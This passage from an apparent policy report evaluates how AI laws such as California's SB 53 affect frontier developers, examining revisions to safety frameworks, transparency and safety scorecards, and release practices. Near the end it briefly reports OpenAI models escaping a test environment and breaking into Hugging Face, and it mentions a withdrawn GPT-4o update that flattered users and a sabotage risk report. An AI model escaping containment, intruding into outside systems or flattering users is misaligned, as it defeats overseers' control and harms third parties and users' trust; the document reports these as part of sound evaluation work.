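
### The split at January 1, 2026

Three of the eight revisions came before SB 53 took effect: Anthropic's in October 2024, OpenAI's in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's in September 2025. The other five came between February and July 2026, from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver. The strict rate rose from 60% (92 of 153 changes) before the law took effect to 67% (160 of 239) afterward. At face value, the increase means developers became less open when California began to require explanations.

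Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and a permutation test supports that caution. If the date made no difference, the three earlier revisions would be like any three picked at random from the eight. There are 56 ways to pick three, and Zhu's counts let us calculate the gap for each. In 11 of the 56, the gap is at least as large as the real one and in the same direction. Averaging the revisions' percentages, so that long documents don't dominate, gives 63% before and 68% after, and 16 of the 56 picks match or exceed that gap. A gap as large as the real one would therefore turn up by chance about 20% of the time by the first measure and 29% by the second.

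With only eight revisions, the test could detect only a large gap. Only the two most extreme of the 56 possible picks would pass the conventional 5% level, since 2/56 is 3.6% and 3/56 is 5.4%. For these revisions, passing would require a gap of at least 11 percentage points.

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear both before and after the date, so an evaluator can compare only these two developers with their own earlier practice. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. On average, silence at the two companies fell by about 8 points, the opposite of the overall result. Their reporting styles also changed, with Anthropic moving from an itemized changelog to a narrative post and Google DeepMind doing the reverse. These style changes might explain both shifts without any effect from the law, although across all eight revisions Zhu could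 not distinguish the effect of style from chance.

Other reasonable choices also change the answer. The table recalculates the comparison from Zhu's counts.

| Way of counting | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rate, all changes pooled | 60% | 67% |
| Strict rate, average of revisions | 63% | 68% |
| Lenient rate, all changes pooled | 23% | 35% |
| Strict rate, average, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only | 65% | 58% |
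| Strict rate, average, adding redlined revisions as 0% silent | 47% | 38% |
| Strict rate, pooled, adding xAI's unexplained changes as silent | 69% | 72% |

The lenient rate shows the largest rise, but 10 of the 56 picks match that rise, and the rate is the figure most sensitive to coding. Including the redlined revisions turns the rise into a fall, because Anthropic published one redline before 2026 and four afterwards. But Anthropic began publishing redlines in May 2025, before SB 53 was law. xAI is missing from the main comparison because it published no account of any revision, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. The measure therefore omits companies that explain none of their revisions, as well as the five developers that have never issued a second version.

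More revisions would reduce the role of chance, but the comparison would still lack a group of developers unaffected by the law and a clear date dividing before from after. Google DeepMind published its "before" revision a week before Newsom signed SB 53, but several weeks after the EU's duties began to apply. SB 53 may not cover Naver, but a single revision from one company is not enough to serve as a control group.

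It is also unclear whether the study tracks the documents that the law regulates. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. SB 53's duty to justify changes may therefore not apply to the revision that contributes the most changes to the "after" group. The compliance framework has an itemized changelog, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them. Anthropic also dropped commitments on security audits from version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. Zhu found weaker counterparts in the compliance framework, but nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that would direct readers to them. OpenAI likewise published a separate governance framework in May 2026. An evaluator who tracks only a developer's older document could conclude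 that a commitment was dropped when it was moved to another document.

Even full compliance with SB 53 might leave the silent revision rate unchanged, because developers can justify revising a framework without listing what they changed. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. This would make later evaluations much easier, but the rate would then measure compliance with the new rule and provide little information about safety.

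The best hint that regulation affected the frameworks is in Microsoft's changelog. Microsoft said it adjusted its review schedule to align with "regulatory obligations", and both SB 53 and the EU Code specify a yearly review. The company seems to have moved from its own stricter schedule to the legal minimum. The change is small, but unlike the pooled rates, it comes with a stated cause.

SB 53 could weaken frameworks more broadly by making promises enforceable, since a company can avoid penalties by promising less. Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far. Across all twelve traced revisions, 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the comparison has most of the same faults as the other one.

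### Weaker promises to pause

The silent revision rate weights every commitment equally, but a promise to stop building a dangerous model matters more than the schedule for reviewing a document. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

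Anthropic loosened this promise twice. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready. It could use simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. The nearest equivalent in version 3.0, from February 2026, applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It would then delay development as needed, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.

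Anthropic did announce the second change. For this one commitment, disclosure improved after SB 53 took effect, but the commitment became weaker. A measure of openness alone would show the improvement but not the weaker commitment.

The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evaluators of AI laws also face this problem of models changing faster than studies can be completed, and in Anthropic's case it contributed to the undoing of a safety commitment.

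The second reason was that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

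Version 3.0 replaces the old commitments and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces public safety goals, which are not binding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Because this addition allows a pause but never requires one, an evaluator cannot check whether Anthropic has complied with it.

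Other companies' revisions also refer to competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" in April 2026. A panel convened by the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, but the texts that Zhu quotes support the panel's general conclusion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their changes before SB 53 was signed, so the loosening did not begin with the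 law.

An evaluator using a simple checklist could miss this. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted eight of twelve frameworks with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting deployment. METR meant this as a description of what the policies have in common. If an evaluator used it as a baseline, Meta would probably still be credited with a deployment condition, because its new framework also contains a condition under which Meta will not release a model, although that condition is easier to satisfy.

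### How long a framework lasts

In 2026, Anthropic released models under fifteen new names, on twelve dates. Over the same period it issued five new versions of its safety framework, 3.0 to 3.4, the last of which took effect on July 8. The framework therefore changed more slowly than the product range, with one new version for every three new model names.

The exact text of Anthropic's framework, however, lasts no longer than a typical model. Version 1.0 was in force for almost thirteen months and version 2.2 for nine, but version 3.0 lasted only five weeks, and versions 3.1 and 3.2 about four weeks each. Customers could use Sonnet 4.5 for fourteen months, longer than any version of the framework has been in force. Anthropic calls the policy "a living document", and an evaluator should expect its text to keep changing.

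Anthropic's revisions to its framework have varied in how many commitments they changed. Only 9 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 carried over to version 3.0 without material change, while version 3.1 left 56 of 61 materially unchanged. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep it to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 changed some capability thresholds.

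The individual commitment is therefore a better unit of evaluation than the whole framework. Outsiders can still check an old commitment against its replacement, which they cannot do with a retired model. Evaluators can trace the pause commitment over more than two years, even though Anthropic rewrote nearly everything around it. This only works if evaluators settle which commitments to track, and the rules for coding them, before they look at the later versions.

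### What companies promise and what they do

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could close much of the gap by copying practices already in use.

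These scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and each score involves some judgment. The team, from SaferAI, discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The specific gaps are still informative. Companies often write that they "may consider" important actions such as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. When a promise is too vague, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken it, so it is hard to measure compliance with SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks.

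Six of the twelve developers' scores soon went out of date, because by July 2026 those developers had replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Zhu writes that such a score "measures a promise the developer no longer makes". Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

A more basic problem is that companies' practices may not match their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method will overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly, and underrate one with good internal practices that it has not written down. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing the model and its test results) despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

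Anthropic has reported smaller lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may have been sensible, but it also makes the deadline easier to meet, so an evaluator who recorded only the percentage of deadlines met could mistake the change for an improvement in the company's practices.

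In November 2026, nine months after loosening its written commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a new frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards and limited employees' use of the model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he presents the company's recent steps as voluntary.

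One self-reported delay is not enough to show that the weaker text made no difference. Anthropic might have waited longer, or acted sooner, under the old wording. But a study of frameworks alone would have recorded Anthropic's loosened promise in February and missed its delay in November. For xAI, it would have recorded the commitment to share results and missed the absent model card.

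## Company scorecards as a record of change over time

Scorecards cover more of a company's behavior than its published framework does. An outside group grades each company on a long list of practices and publishes the results, usually once or twice a year. The series continues after companies retire individual models, which makes it attractive to evaluators. Two such series overlap with the new AI laws. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute runs the AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel grades how responsibly companies behave. This is the panel that criticized the retreat from pause commitments.

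### How the transparency index works

The transparency index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each "yes" earns one point. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much compute it used in a model's final training run, and another is whether it discloses a whistleblower protection policy. About a quarter of the current indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability. The rest cover topics such as training data, energy use and customers, so a company can gain or lose many points without changing anything that SB 53 regulates.

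The team scores each company on one flagship model. Two team members answer every question independently, and companies can then dispute the answers or supply more information. In the latest edition, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 answers. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.75, compared with about 0.6 on the same scale for Zhu's coding of silent changes. The companies' responses then raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so a company's willingness to engage with the team affects its score.

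The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten developers, who averaged 37 points. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40.7 in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) concluded that earlier progress had deteriorated. The project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), still presents that edition as the latest, so the series has no scores yet from after SB 53 took effect.

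Six companies appear in all three editions. The table shows their scores, calculated from the totals and changes that Wan and colleagues report. Their paper gives two 2025 scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28), and only the higher figures reproduce the published average.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
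| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

The six companies' average score rose and then fell, as the full list's did, but it fell by 11 points instead of 17. It also ended 7 points above where it started, and nearly all of that gain came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses. The other five averaged 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025. Some of their individual scores changed much more over the two years. Amazon gained 27 points, while Meta lost 23 and OpenAI lost 13. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

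### How much of the trend comes from the method

For the first edition in 2023, the team searched for public information itself. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports answering them, which could include information they had never published. The reports contained new information bearing on an average of 16.6 questions, and the eight developers in both editions gained an average of 19 points, so the new procedure probably accounts for most of the rise.

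AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI allow a fairly clean comparison, because the team scored each of them on the same model both times. AI21 gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, while Meta gained 6 for Llama 2 and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. The company, the model and the questions stayed the same, so AI21's gain must come from what it was willing to disclose when asked. The new information was useful, and outsiders can still read it. But if a transparency law had taken effect that winter, an evaluator could easily have credited the law with a gain that came from a questionnaire.

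About 11 points of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies left the list and four joined it. The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, whereas the five that left had averaged about 63 the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

The number of companies writing their own reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the team approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. The team filled in the forms for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. Part of this gap reflects real differences in openness. On six questions whose answers are necessarily public, such as whether the model's weights are available, companies that wrote reports averaged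 4.6 and the others 3.5. But that gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that writing the report also affects the score.

Seven companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their average score fell from 56.0 to 54.1. Comparing only companies scored in both years reduces the fall from 17 points to 6, and also requiring the same reporting method reduces it to 2. The 2-point figure may understate the decline, since a company that is becoming more secretive may also stop filling in questionnaires. It also excludes Mistral, which lost 37 points, the most of any company, and includes both a gain of 31 points at IBM and a loss of 29 at Meta.

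None of these calculations can correct for the change in the questions. In 2025 the team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Many became stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, and now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for after the initial training. Others became easier. Some now require only the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and a company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. The changes probably made the questions harder overall, so the seven companies may even have become slightly more open by the old standard.

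The usual remedy for a break like this is to score one year with both sets of questions and use the difference in scores to join the two series. An evaluator could do some of this now, because the team publishes every company's report, but the 2024 reports don't contain answers to questions added later.

Some declines in disclosure remain after every adjustment. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, but Meta published neither a technical report nor a comparable list for Llama 4. Specific disclosures like these are better evidence for a study of a law than the average score is, because anyone can check whether a company still makes them.

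A company's score can also change because a different model is assessed. Meta was scored on Llama 2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025, and the difference could reflect a lasting change of policy or one poorly documented release. Mistral lost a point for open weights because its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to Medium 3, which is closed.

### How the AI Safety Index works

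The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies by expert judgment, unlike the transparency index, which relies on counting. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They draw on public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies that includes questions about safety teams. Seven experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. They grade against an absolute standard, and each decides how to weight the indicators. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across domains.

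Thirty-five of the 37 indicators also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so the questions are far more stable than those of the transparency index. The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, fall under current harms. The table also includes scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which graded seven companies, including Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu AI.

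| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey, Winter 2025 / Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes / Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes / Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes / Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | No / Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes / Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | No / No |
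| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes / No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No / No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded / No |

The top three companies' scores hardly changed between the last two editions. The letter grades make the change look larger than it was, because a loss of 0.03 points dropped OpenAI below the cutoff for a C+. Below the top three, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

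xAI answered the survey for the winter edition but not the summer one, and Meta did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains. Meta's information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+, which contributed about 0.1 of its 0.22-point overall gain. xAI's fell from C to D, which contributed about 0.17 of its 0.52-point loss. The survey does not account for all of these changes, but an evaluator would want to know how much it accounts for before concluding that either company had changed its practices.

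The panel also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and criticized the lack of any procedure connecting the company's risk thresholds to its deployment decisions. It credited Meta with more internal and external testing and a more detailed framework. Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C-, even though Meta had weakened its promise not to release high-risk models. The panel noticed the weaker promise, but a single grade combines it with everything else in the framework.

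xAI's result in current harms shows another limit. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to undress photographs of real people, including minors. But xAI already had an F in that domain in the winter edition, so its letter could not get any worse. Scores with a floor are least sensitive at the companies where an evaluator might most want to detect deterioration.

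DeepSeek's scores suggest roughly how much grades can move for reasons unrelated to long-term change. The company gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, and it did not answer the survey in either of the last two editions. Grades probably swing widely when graders have little evidence, although DeepSeek could have improved sharply and then relapsed within a year. If the swings are mostly noise, Meta's gain of 0.22 is well within it, and xAI's loss, which is about as large as DeepSeek's, could be noise too.

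The graders also changed: six of the eight people on the winter panel stayed, two left and one joined. In a domain with five graders, replacing one with someone a full letter stricter would lower every company's grade by 0.2. The top three companies' grades moved little, so this probably did not happen across all domains. The simplest check would be to recalculate both editions using only the graders who took part in both. Outsiders cannot do this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but the institute could publish them under anonymous labels.

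### Flagship models in a company's score

Much of the AI Safety Index still depends on particular models. The risk assessment domain covers how companies tested their current flagship model, and four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain are benchmark results for that model. Since the six domains count equally, between a sixth and a third of a company's overall score depends on a model it will soon replace.

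In the summer edition, the panel assessed Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 by the end of June, before the institute published the grades. The winter edition's evidence also predated major releases. It stopped on November 8, 2025, and Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models before the grades came out in December.

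The choice of flagship can also make a steady practice look erratic. Reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and it is slow and expensive. If a company consistently ran one on every third model, its grade would still depend on which model was the flagship when evidence collection ended. Recording the share of a company's models that received a trial would avoid this problem.

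### What the scores imply about the EU Code

The eight companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice average 45.0 points on the transparency index, compared with 33.8 for the five that did not sign. The eight include xAI, which signed only part of the Code. The difference does not by itself show that the Code makes companies more open.

The timing rules out most of that effect. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after companies had prepared their reports and while the team was already scoring them. Wan and colleagues believe it had minimal influence on the scores. They have reason to know the Code well, since Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write it. The 11.2-point gap is therefore best understood as a difference that already existed between the companies that chose to sign and those that did not.

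Several factors could explain such a difference. Signing is easiest for a company that already discloses most of what the Code requires. Companies with many European customers have more to gain from a good relationship with the regulator, and no company based outside the United States and Europe signed. IBM and Writer, two signatories with high scores, sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Such companies would probably be relatively open even without a Code.

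The gap is also sensitive to single companies. It shrinks to 4 points without IBM and grows to 19 if xAI counts as a non-signatory. If signing were unrelated to transparency, the five non-signatories would be like five companies picked at random from the thirteen. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five, 290 (23%) produce a gap at least as large in the same direction.

Comparing changes in scores instead of levels would make the selection problem worse here, even though it cancels out any fixed difference between the groups. Between 2024 and 2025, the seven signatories with scores in both years lost 2.4 points on average, while the two non-signatories, AI21 and Meta, lost 19. An evaluator using this comparison would credit the Code with a benefit of almost 17 points over a period when it can have had little effect. The two groups were already on different paths, or at least Meta was.

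The AI Safety Index is even less suitable for this purpose, because signing the Code is one of its indicators. Signatories would get some credit for signing even if it had changed nothing else.

### Looking for an effect of SB 53

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the last two editions of the AI Safety Index in November 2025 and June 2026, before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The average score of the eight companies that appear in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the law made companies less safe.

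The three Chinese companies can serve as a rough comparison group, since California's law presumably influences them less. Their scores fell by 0.30 points on average, while the five American companies' scores fell by 0.08. On this reading, the law kept American scores 0.22 points higher than they would otherwise have been. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in 6 of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight companies, or about 11%.

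But the estimate depends on the starting point. Companies could have begun adapting to SB 53 before the winter edition, so the summer 2025 edition might be a better baseline. From then until summer 2026, the five American companies gained 0.03 points on average, and the two Chinese companies with scores in both editions gained 0.18. With this baseline, the law's apparent effect changes from a benefit of 0.22 points to a harm of 0.15, mainly because the Chinese companies' scores rose temporarily in the winter edition.

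The law may also affect how graders score companies. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gave graders the relevant provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill alongside the evidence for each domain, and told them to treat the provisions as background, not as a grading rule. Even so, graders may be less impressed by a practice once they know the law requires it. A law could then improve companies' practices but also raise the standard for judging them, leaving the scores unchanged.

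### The limit set by the number of companies

Suppose the scores had none of these problems, and a law covered three of six otherwise similar companies. The clearest possible result would be for every covered company to improve more than every uncovered one.

There are 20 ways to choose which three of six companies the law covers:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 720 / 36 = 20.

Only one of the 20 possible choices puts the three biggest improvers in the covered group. If the law had no effect and each choice was equally likely, this result would occur by chance 1 time in 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. A two-sided test, which also allows for the law making things worse, cannot go below 0.10. If the third-biggest improvement came from a company outside the law and the fourth-biggest from a covered one, the one-sided p-value from a test based on rankings would rise to 0.10.

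Scoring more models per company would give a more precise estimate of each company's improvement, but it would not add to the 20 possible choices of which companies are covered, because the law applies to companies. Twice-yearly editions have the same limitation. Only adding companies would increase the number of choices. With five covered and five not, there are 252, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value falls to 0.004.

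Of the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, four signed the EU Code and two did not. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, so the smallest possible p-value for a difference between the two groups is 1/15, or 0.067. No pattern of scores among these companies could pass the conventional 5% level.

Real laws also violate the assumption that each choice is equally likely, because lawmakers deliberately cover the largest companies. The companies are also less independent than the calculation requires. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same answer on 85 of the 100 transparency indicators, while two companies with their total scores would agree on about 51 by chance. If rivals copy each other's disclosures, the effective sample is even smaller, much as clustered model versions count for less than independent ones.

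### Single indicators as outcomes

An evaluator can learn more from these indexes by looking at individual indicators. Some, such as those on risk thresholds and outside evaluators, match duties under SB 53. In the 2025 transparency index, 7 of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds and 5 named the outside parties hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI were among those that did not name them. These figures date from shortly before the law took effect, and the next edition could show whether the companies it covers have changed what they disclose.

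The EU's AI Act provides a clearer test because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they signed the Code. Wan and colleagues predicted that this requirement would raise scores from 2026 onward, and they aligned some of their questions with the official template. The baseline is low, with companies earning an average of 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data and eight of the thirteen earning none.

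If the law works as intended, scores on these questions should rise while scores on questions it does not address, such as how a company divides its computing power among teams, stay about the same. Comparing the two sets of questions within each company would cancel out any general shift towards openness or secrecy. It would not cancel out the effect of who writes the report, because that effect is largest for questions about training data and compute, so the evaluator would have to compare only companies that report in the same way both times. A rise would show that companies had complied by publishing the required summaries, but not whether anybody was safer as a result.

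### The case for scorecards and the case against

Scorecards have faults, but unlike most other sources, they apply the same questions to companies in different countries, including companies that a given law does not cover, and they began before the laws took effect. Anyone can read the results. The Stanford team also publishes the underlying reports, so outsiders can see that most of the 2025 fall in scores came from changes in method.

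Scorecards can also improve the behavior they measure. In the 2024 edition of the index, Bommasani and colleagues recall an audit that found face recognition systems from three companies performed much worse for some groups than for others. A year later, those three systems had improved considerably, while two systems new to the audit had gaps similar to those first found in the other three. Such improvement is good for the public, but it makes the effect of a law harder to measure, because companies may face publicity from a scorecard and pressure from a regulator at the same time.

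The more serious objection is that the transparency index measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 3 published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. A company earns its point for publishing that evidence, whatever it shows. The Future of Life Institute tries to judge conduct more directly but relies mainly on public information. It concedes that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

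In July 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad evaluations and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The grade may still have been right, since the institute's staff had stopped collecting evidence in early June and OpenAI does test its models extensively. But companies score higher in this domain for running a wider range of tests, and the accident happened because OpenAI did not contain one of its tests.

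Seven companies appear in the December 2025 editions of both indexes, and their rankings correlate at about 0.7. Both put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three, but xAI is fourth of the seven in one and last in the other. Both indexes reward companies for publishing documents, so even close agreement between them would offer only limited reassurance about harm.

Both indexes depend on judgment in choosing the questions as well as in grading. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index concern signing, endorsing or responding to something. One is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still run a careful testing program, so an evaluator of SB 53 should probably leave this indicator out.

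Finally, companies know the questions in advance and can tailor their answers to them. The Stanford team gave companies sample answers in 2025, and almost every disclosure in IBM's report copies the samples' format. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Tailoring did some good here, because IBM published information that no other company had. The Future of Life Institute likewise lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, are worthwhile, but the institute's index also gives examples of companies whose treatment of whistleblowers does not match their written policies. An evaluator could guard against this by adding a few questions that companies do not see in advance and checking whether companies improve as much on those as on the published ones.

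## Safety teams and release procedures as measurable practices

A safety framework records what a company promises, and scorecards depend mostly on what it publishes. To learn what a company does, an evaluator needs facts such as how many days outsiders were given to test a model, when employees began using it and how many people work on safety. Few of these facts are public.

### What a release leaves on record

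The number of days between a model's release and its safety report is the easiest fact to record about a release. Both dates are usually public, and SB 53 now requires a report at the release of each new frontier model. An evaluator would also want to know how long testing lasted, whether outsiders tested the model before release, who could have stopped the release, and whether anyone had assessed the risks of using the model inside the company.

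Much of the comparable evidence on these questions comes from the survey behind the 2026 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute asked 34 questions, covering whistleblowing (16), outside testing (6), internal use (3), and safety practices, frameworks and teams (9). Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The testing questions concerned each company's most capable public model, but the questionnaire was out of date for OpenAI. It listed GPT-5, while OpenAI's answers were about GPT-5.5.

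All five companies except Z.ai had commissioned outside tests before release, but the amount of testing varied widely. Meta listed eight organizations, whereas Anthropic named one, the UK AI Security Institute, for cybersecurity, and referred readers to its system cards for the rest. A missing tester does not always reflect badly on the company. OpenAI explained that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and already had a longer project under way with OpenAI.

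The survey's only question about the length of testing was about the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had. Two companies chose "more than two weeks". A company that gave one group three weeks and five others two days would give the same answer as one that gave all six three weeks.

Testers also have limited control over what the public learns. They need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. The changes may well have been harmless, but an evaluator who recorded only that Google DeepMind tested the model would not know that customers received a slightly different one.

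It is harder to establish who could have stopped a release. The index's expert panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a veto exists if nobody has used it. Actual interventions are better evidence, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 or OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. But interventions are rare, and a company that never needs to intervene should not score worse for it.

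Internal use is the least publicly documented. OpenAI told the institute that many teams inside the company already had its model by the time outsiders finished testing it. In that case, "tested before release" was true only for customers, not for the employees who used the model first.

### A record of three Claude releases

The table applies some of these measures to three Anthropic models. It covers METR's part in each release because METR examined all three. The entries come from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the text of that report (Anthropic, 2025), and METR's accounts of its work on Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1.

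| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2025 | February 5, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
| Document | Pilot risk report, October 28, 2025 | Sabotage risk report, February 11, 2026 | System card, September 1, 2026 |
| Delay after release | About five months | 6 days | None |
| METR's findings published | With the report | March 12, 2026 | In the system card |
| METR's work | Review of the written report | Review of the written report | Assessment before release |
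| What METR had | Unredacted report | Unredacted report and other material | 10 business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview |

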